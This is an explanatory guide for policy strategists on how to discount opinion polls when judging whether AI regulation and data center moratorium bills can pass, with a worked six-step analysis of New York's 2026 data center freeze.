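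The budget bill is a counterexample. Several national polls in June 2025 found more Americans against it than for it, but Trump signed it into law three days after the Senate removed the AI clause. Its tax and spending provisions were the Republican Party's main priority for the year, and few Republicans in Congress were willing to vote against them. The AI clause mattered much less to most of those members, and their own governors wanted it removed.

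## How to discount a poll when judging whether a policy can pass

A strategist choosing which AI bill to spend a year on will probably find a favourable poll for each. The six steps below help to judge which bills could pass. Steps 1 to 5 reduce a poll's headline support figure to a more cautious estimate of public support. Step 6 combines that estimate with evidence from outside the polls.

### Step 1: read the questionnaire and check the sponsor and sample

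Press releases leave out most of what matters, so the strategist needs the whole questionnaire, including the exact wording, the answer options and the questions asked just before. The pollster behind cauldronllc gives the same advice in *Accidentally Leading Respondents* and explains how slanted questions can arise without bad faith. Clients want their usual phrases and can find neutral wording hostile, and the pollster may lack the leverage to refuse. If a sponsor will not release the wording, the strategist should give the poll no weight.

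The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) uses the term "push poll" only for political telemarketing disguised as research. It accepts message testing, in which a real survey measures how people react to an argument. The California Chamber of Commerce's question on SB 1047 was slanted, but it came from a real survey. A strategist should therefore reject its 28% as an estimate of support but keep it as evidence of the effect that line of attack can have.

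Sponsors can influence a question in subtler ways. *Most NJ voters want temporary halt to building data centers, poll finds* (Friedman, 2026) reports that 65% of New Jersey voters favoured halting data center construction until the state builds more power plants, and 32% were opposed. The International Union of Operating Engineers, whose members run heavy machinery on building sites, sponsored the poll. The question ties the pause to new power plants, which would give the union's members work. Many people may want those plants anyway, so support for a pause alone could be lower.

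A poll's sample usually needs a smaller correction than its wording. David Shor, who runs Blue Rose Research, told Matthews (2020) that polls went wrong in 2020 mainly because Democrats, stuck at home and excited about politics, had become much more willing than Republicans to answer surveys. But the Pew Research Center checked 48 questions on issues and found that errors as large as those in some 2020 election polls would change the answers by less than one point on average. For example, if a sample has four points too many Democrats and four too few Republicans, and the parties differ by 20 points on a question, the overall result is off by only 0.8 points.

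### Step 2: prefer two-sided wordings and take the lowest result

The strategist should use the lowest figure from questions that describe the bill accurately and give both sides' case. Sponsors tend to publish their best results, so taking the lowest offsets some of that selection. For SB 1047, that figure is the 59% from July 2024. The rule excludes the 77% to 80% from the sponsors' one-sided questions and the 28% from the Chamber's misleading one.

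Questions that offer a rival policy belong in the comparison too. In a British experiment, YouGov asked each of 2,155 people one of three questions about the government's plan to remove migrants who cross the Channel in small boats. Support was 53% when the question used the government's language and 48% when it called the migrants refugees. When the question offered faster processing of asylum claims as an alternative, 37% chose removal, 16 points below the first version, and about as many chose the alternative. YouGov cautions that the lower figure does not mean the policy is unpopular, since people may support several ways of dealing with the same problem. The result still matters for a bill, because legislators nearly always have a milder version available.

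Two-sided questions have a weakness of their own, because explaining a proposal can raise support for it. Chung, Trollip and colleagues (2022), in *Putting Things in Context*, tested this on 12,053 American adults for the polling firm HarrisX. They chose four subjects that few people follow closely, and gave random groups no background, neutral background, favourable background or unfavourable background. On blockchain regulation, the closest subject to AI, the results were:

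| Background given | Support | Oppose | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 21% | 50% |
| Neutral | 41% | 21% | 38% |
| Favourable | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| Unfavourable | 37% | 22% | 41% |

Even unfavourable background information raised support by nine points on this subject and by six on average across the four subjects. The exception was plant-based meat, where criticism raised opposition by seven points. Chung and colleagues did not test why criticism raised support, but perhaps any description makes a proposal sound like something experts have already considered. A strategist should also look for a question asked without explanation, because most constituents will know no more about an AI bill than its name.

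### Step 3: correct for acquiescence

If the best available question uses an agree/disagree format, the strategist can use the acquiescence formula, with a rate of 5% to 12%, to remove people who would agree with any statement. Reported support of 60% then falls to between 55% and 58%, and 86% falls to 84% or 85%. Questions that make people choose between two policies don't need this correction, and applying it would discount the poll twice for the same bias. These questions still need a realistic alternative and a "not sure" option. TechNet's question, which asked people to choose between one national policy and fifty state policies, had neither.

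### Step 4: test the policy against the opponents' best argument and a named cost

Campaigns for ballot measures routinely test how well support holds up against opposing arguments. *Forecasting Issue Elections through Message Testing* describes the usual design, in which the pollster asks for people's opinion before giving any information, then presents a series of mostly negative arguments. Asking the first question again at the end shows how much support the arguments removed. According to the Center for Politics, leading political pollsters consulted by AAPOR's standards chair in 2006 called message testing a vital part of any serious campaign and were careful to distinguish it from push polling.

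For an AI bill, the cost should be concrete enough for someone to resent, such as a six-month delay to a new model, a higher subscription price or the loss of a number of local jobs. Opponents should write their own argument, or at least approve it. If they won't help, the strategist can use the wording of their advertisements.

Two tax measures failed in November 2020 after polling well. In Illinois, polls had suggested that up to two-thirds of voters backed a higher income tax on the rich, but the measure got 45%, according to the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Opponents had warned that the change would eventually raise everyone's taxes. In California, about half of voters supported higher property taxes on businesses throughout the autumn, and as few as 21% opposed them in one poll. The measure lost by 52% to 48%, according to City Journal, the same institute's magazine.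 Support barely fell, but most of the undecided voted no. When a well-funded opposition is likely, the cautious assumption is that people who answer "not sure" will oppose the bill.

#### How large a discount to use when nobody has run the test

Practitioners disagree about how much support a policy loses between a poll and a vote. According to The Trace (2022), a news site on gun violence, Nate Cohn compared polls with ballot results for *The New York Times* in four states that voted on background checks for guns or ammunition. The largest shortfall was in Nevada, where the vote was 36 points lower than polls suggested. A columnist in The Hill replied that three of the four measures had won, and trusted the polls more than the ballots. *National Polls, State Ballots Measure Different 'Public Opinions'* (Moore, 2022) argues that the two measure different things, so neither should simply be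 treated as a corrected version of the other.

Jonathan Robinson compared about 200 ballot results with estimates of state opinion. He told Grossmann that the correlation between the two was 0.6 to 0.7, that the gap was smallest on issues where the public was already divided, and that the truth probably lies in some "smart averaging" of polls and ballots. Nevada's background checks had 86% support in the estimates and 50% at the ballot, so a plain average would be 68%.

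Robinson and the political scientists Warshaw and Sides ran an experiment in 2022 to find out why ballot measure results differ from polls. They asked about Medicaid expansion, parental consent for abortion, background checks and marijuana, using ordinary poll wording, wording that stressed a change from current law, or the language of a ballot measure. In *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?* (2023), they concluded that reluctance to change the law explains some of the gap but not all of it, and does not always shift answers in the expected direction. According to Robinson, the people whose answers shifted were mostly unsure or only weakly in favour.

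An analysis of about 80 California ballot measures, published by the politics site Fox and Hounds Daily, found that most lost support as the election approached, by an average of 6.6 points a month. Support could not fall that fast for a whole year, so the figure probably describes the end of a campaign better than the months before it. Dean Bonner, a survey director at the institute that ran the polls, explained that early polls measure opinion before any "No" campaign exists. Most polls on AI bills are taken at that early stage.

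These results support a range of discounts. A policy with no organised opponents may need none, as with Maine's ban on foreign election spending. For a contested AI bill known only from a one-sided poll, 15 to 20 points is a reasonable guess, because support for SB 1047 was roughly that much lower when pollsters added the other side's case. About 35 points is a worst case. All of these figures describe voters, who decide referendums themselves. For a bill in a legislature, the discount estimates how much public support might remain after opponents campaign against it, not how many members will vote for it.

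### Step 5: weigh the result by salience

Dividing support by opposition gives the point at which backing a bill stops gaining a legislator votes. If 62% favour a bill and 25% oppose it, a legislator who backs it gains votes unless opponents are more than about two and a half times as likely as supporters to change their vote over it. The best available guides to how likely people are to do so are the share who name the issue among their top two and the number of organisations that will spend money or turn up at a hearing. Where both are low, even a well-tested majority is weak evidence of how the legislature will vote.

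Salience can rise suddenly, and the strategist then has to repeat the step. After mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde in May 2022, 48% of Americans called gun control a top priority for Congress by mid-June, almost as many as the 51% who said the same of the economy. Congress passed a gun law that month. McDermott and Jones (2022), in *Because It Can Explain the Conditions Needed to Pass Bipartisan Gun Legislation*, note that it left out universal background checks, which 89% supported. High salience helped get the law through the Senate, but the negotiators still chose which popular provisions to include.

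### Step 6: start from the base rate and update

The strategist now puts the poll aside and asks how often similar bills become law. In the states, 5% to 10% of AI bills that bind companies become law each year. The calculation below uses 10%, and its other numbers are illustrative.

Suppose 90% of the bills that pass and 80% of those that fail poll above 60%. Polling above 60% then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.80, or 1.125, which raises a 10% chance of passing to only about 11%. A signal with a ratio of 4 would raise it to about 31%. Sponsorship by the chair of the relevant committee might be such a signal, if 40% of enacted bills had it and only 10% of failed ones did. A strategist can check this in the legislature's records by taking a few dozen technology bills from recent sessions and counting how many in each group had a chair as sponsor.

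Steps 1 to 5 make the poll more informative. For example, if 70% of enacted bills but only 45% of failed bills would keep 60% support after the opponents' best argument, the likelihood ratio is 1.56. Keeping that support would then raise a bill's chance of passing from 10% to about 15%. This gain is small, but several times larger than the gain from the raw topline.

Signals often overlap, and multiplying their ratios then overstates the chance that a policy will pass. For example, a chair may sponsor a bill because it is popular, or because the industry has already dropped its objections. When several signals share a cause, the strategist should use only the strongest. The strategist should also look for signals that lower the odds, such as a governor's public doubts.

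### The New York data center bill in six steps

New York's legislature passed a 12-month freeze on permits for large data centers on 4 June 2026. Three weeks later, before Governor Hochul had acted on the bill, a strategist could have asked how likely it was to become law by the end of the year.

Siena Research Institute (2026) interviewed 1,120 registered voters on 17–23 June, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. Siena is a university pollster and was not campaigning for the bill. According to Newsday, 46% thought the pause was good for New York, 21% thought it was bad, and 33% said neither or had no opinion. The poll passes step 1, with the reservation that Siena asked about the pause alongside other measures from the end of the session, including utility rebates, which may have made it look like part of a popular package.

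For step 2, the strategist could compare the 46% with a poll that offered a milder alternative. Empire Center's *Opinion Poll 2026* (2026), from a fiscally conservative think tank in Albany, surveyed 600 likely voters and found that 59% would require data centers to take steps to stop energy prices rising, while about a third would not allow data centers under any circumstances. A temporary pause is less drastic than a permanent refusal, so support for a pause when voters are offered a realistic alternative probably lies between a third and 46%.

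Acquiescence matters little here, because Siena asked people to choose between good and bad. Even if 12% of respondents had said "good" automatically, 39% of the rest would support the policy and 24% would oppose it.

The evidence on step 4 is thin. The obvious argument against the pause is lost investment, which Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) later put at $10 billion, but Siena's question did not mention it. The nearest test is a national poll reported in The Center Square's *Local governments should be cautious about data center approvals* (2026), in which 62% of 2,585 registered voters wanted local governments to be cautious, while 24% wanted them to encourage data centers because of jobs, tax revenue and the digital economy. Caution did well against those benefits, but it is a much weaker commitment than stopping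 permits for a year.

The data center pause had low salience. Siena did not find that it was a top priority, despite the radio station WSHU's headline, *New statewide poll shows voters put affordability, data center moratorium at top* (2026). Siena Research Institute's *Hochul Favorability & Approval Ratings Edge Up* (2026) reports that 77% of respondents named the cost of living as one of their two most important issues, with affordable housing and crime a distant second and third. The pause may have mattered more than this ranking implies if some voters connected data centers with their electricity bills. With 46% for and 21% against, the pause would gain more votes than it lost unless opponents were more than 2.2 times as likely as supporters to switch their votes over it. Supporters were also organised, and the NY Renews coalition, which represents nearly 400 environmental, labour and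 community groups, urged Hochul to sign.

Step 6 uses a count by the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research centre in Albany, which found that 14 states had considered a moratorium by June. Leaving out New York, none of the other 13 had enacted one. When an event has never happened in *n* attempts, a common rule of thumb puts its chance next time at 1/(*n* + 2), which here is 1/15, or about 7%. But the New York bill had already passed both chambers. Every bill that becomes law does so, but among the other 13 states only Maine's bill had. The likelihood ratio is therefore 13, which raises the odds from 1/14 to 13/14, a chance of 48%. Adding the Siena poll with an illustrative ratio of 1.125 raises the chance to 51%.

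That estimate depends heavily on a single veto, and some of the 13 states had not finished with their bills. New York governors also sign most of the bills they receive, which would justify a higher figure. But AP's *Nation’s first state moratorium on data centers vetoed by Maine’s governor* (2026) reports that Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it did not exempt a project that would bring jobs to a former mill town. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* reports that the bill's sponsor, Melanie Sachs, chaired the legislature's joint energy committee. A chair's support can get a bill out of committee without getting it past the governor, so any ratio for that signal should count laws, not bills that passed the legislature.

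Hochul then took a route the question had not covered, an order on 14 July that paused projects needing more than 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). The order showed that she agreed with the bill's aim, but it also gave her a reason not to sign it. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that in early December the bill was still on its way to her desk and legislators were rallying for it. An even chance of a statute had been a fair estimate in June. The chance of any statewide pause was higher, and a strategist who cared more about the pause than the bill should have estimated it separately.

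### What polls are still good for

Polls are most reliable for tracking trends, provided that the wording stays the same, as in Annenberg's repeated question on local data centers. Siena's two polls are a poor guide to the trend because the figure rose from 46% in June to 52% in August only after the question changed from whether the bill was good for New York to whether the state's moratorium was the right decision. *Siena Poll Of Likely New York State Voters* also covered likely voters, not all registered ones. Dreksler and colleagues list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in research on AI opinion.

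Polling each provision separately can show which one has the least support, as the July 2024 questionnaire did for the new state office in SB 1047. Sponsors can then decide whether to drop that provision before opponents make it the centre of their campaign.

Polls also show whether opinion crosses party lines. In Siena's August poll, 61% of Democrats and 51% of independents supported the moratorium, and Republicans favoured it by 40% to 27%. In a poll of 760 likely voters in Pennsylvania the same month, six in ten opposed building data centers for AI, but just over half of Republicans were in favour (Inquirer, 2026). A New York legislator could reasonably expect some Republican votes for a pause, while one in Pennsylvania would need to be more careful. Developers could also expect resistance in Pennsylvania based on the poll, and data centers had already become a contentious issue in the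 race for governor.

Officials who misjudge their voters may change their minds when they see a poll of the voters they worry about. During the 2022 gun negotiations, the Republican senator John Cornyn reportedly showed colleagues internal polling in which gun owners broadly supported the specific provisions under discussion. McDermott and Jones think this probably helped sway the 15 Republicans who voted for the bill. Unlike a typical advocacy release, Cornyn's poll surveyed the group the senators feared, covered the actual provisions, and came from a colleague they trusted. An equivalent for AI might be a poll of small technology firms in a legislator's district, presented by a member of the same party.

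### Evidence to put beside a poll

Each of these sources fills a gap that an ordinary topline leaves.

| Evidence | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Message test with rebuttals | How much support survives an attack | Respondents hear each argument once, not for months |
| Poll in a key legislator's district | Opinion among the voters that member answers to | Small samples, and often an advocate as sponsor |
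| Survey of legislative staff | What offices believe voters care about | Staff may guess wrongly or answer politically |
| Referendum on a similar measure | A choice with consequences | Covers only places where organisers forced a vote |
| Coalition list | Who will lobby, testify and return next year | Many signatories may do nothing |

A district poll and a coalition list are usually the best value for a single bill. The poll costs less than a large national survey, and the list costs almost nothing. The strategist should list the opponents too. AP found developers, chambers of commerce, technology companies, labour unions and electric utilities opposing data center moratoriums. In New York, labour groups also appear among the supporters, so a legislator there could not settle the question by siding with the unions.

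### The danger of discounting too much

Someone who applied the six steps mechanically in early 2026 would have dismissed the anger over data centers. National polls ranked AI far down the list of voters' concerns, few congressional staff thought it would matter in the midterms, and no state had passed a moratorium. But in Maine, an intense local backlash against a couple of proposed projects helped push a moratorium quickly through the legislature, according to WBUR (2026). The law firm McGuireWoods told the industry to take the episode seriously even though the bill was vetoed, in *Maine’s Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry* (2026). By mid-July, AI's advocates feared that New York's pause would embolden Democrats elsewhere, Long and Webb reported in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (2026).

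Local governments moved faster still. *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing 2026) cites a tracker that counted 28 local measures by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later. The count includes ordinary regulations as well as moratoriums, but a base rate from 2025 would still have been badly out of date by the summer.

Base rates are a good guide only if the future resembles the years they come from, so a strategist should give them less weight when answers to an identically worded question are changing quickly, when the burden falls on identifiable neighbours, or when towns have begun to act before the state does. National salience figures are also the wrong ones for a local fight, because a few hundred angry residents can fill a council chamber and still be too few to show up in a survey of a thousand Americans.

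Discounting a poll too heavily can also lead a strategist to drop a bill too early, because a low chance this year is not always a reason to give up. A strategist who gave SB 1047's successor a one-in-ten chance after the 2024 veto, and dropped it for that reason, would have missed the law that Newsom signed twelve months later. Where a loss does little harm and a revised bill can return, a 10% chance each year gives about a 41% chance of passing within five years, if the years are independent. The estimate from step 6 should therefore guide whether to pursue a bill, how much to spend on it, and whether to narrow it.
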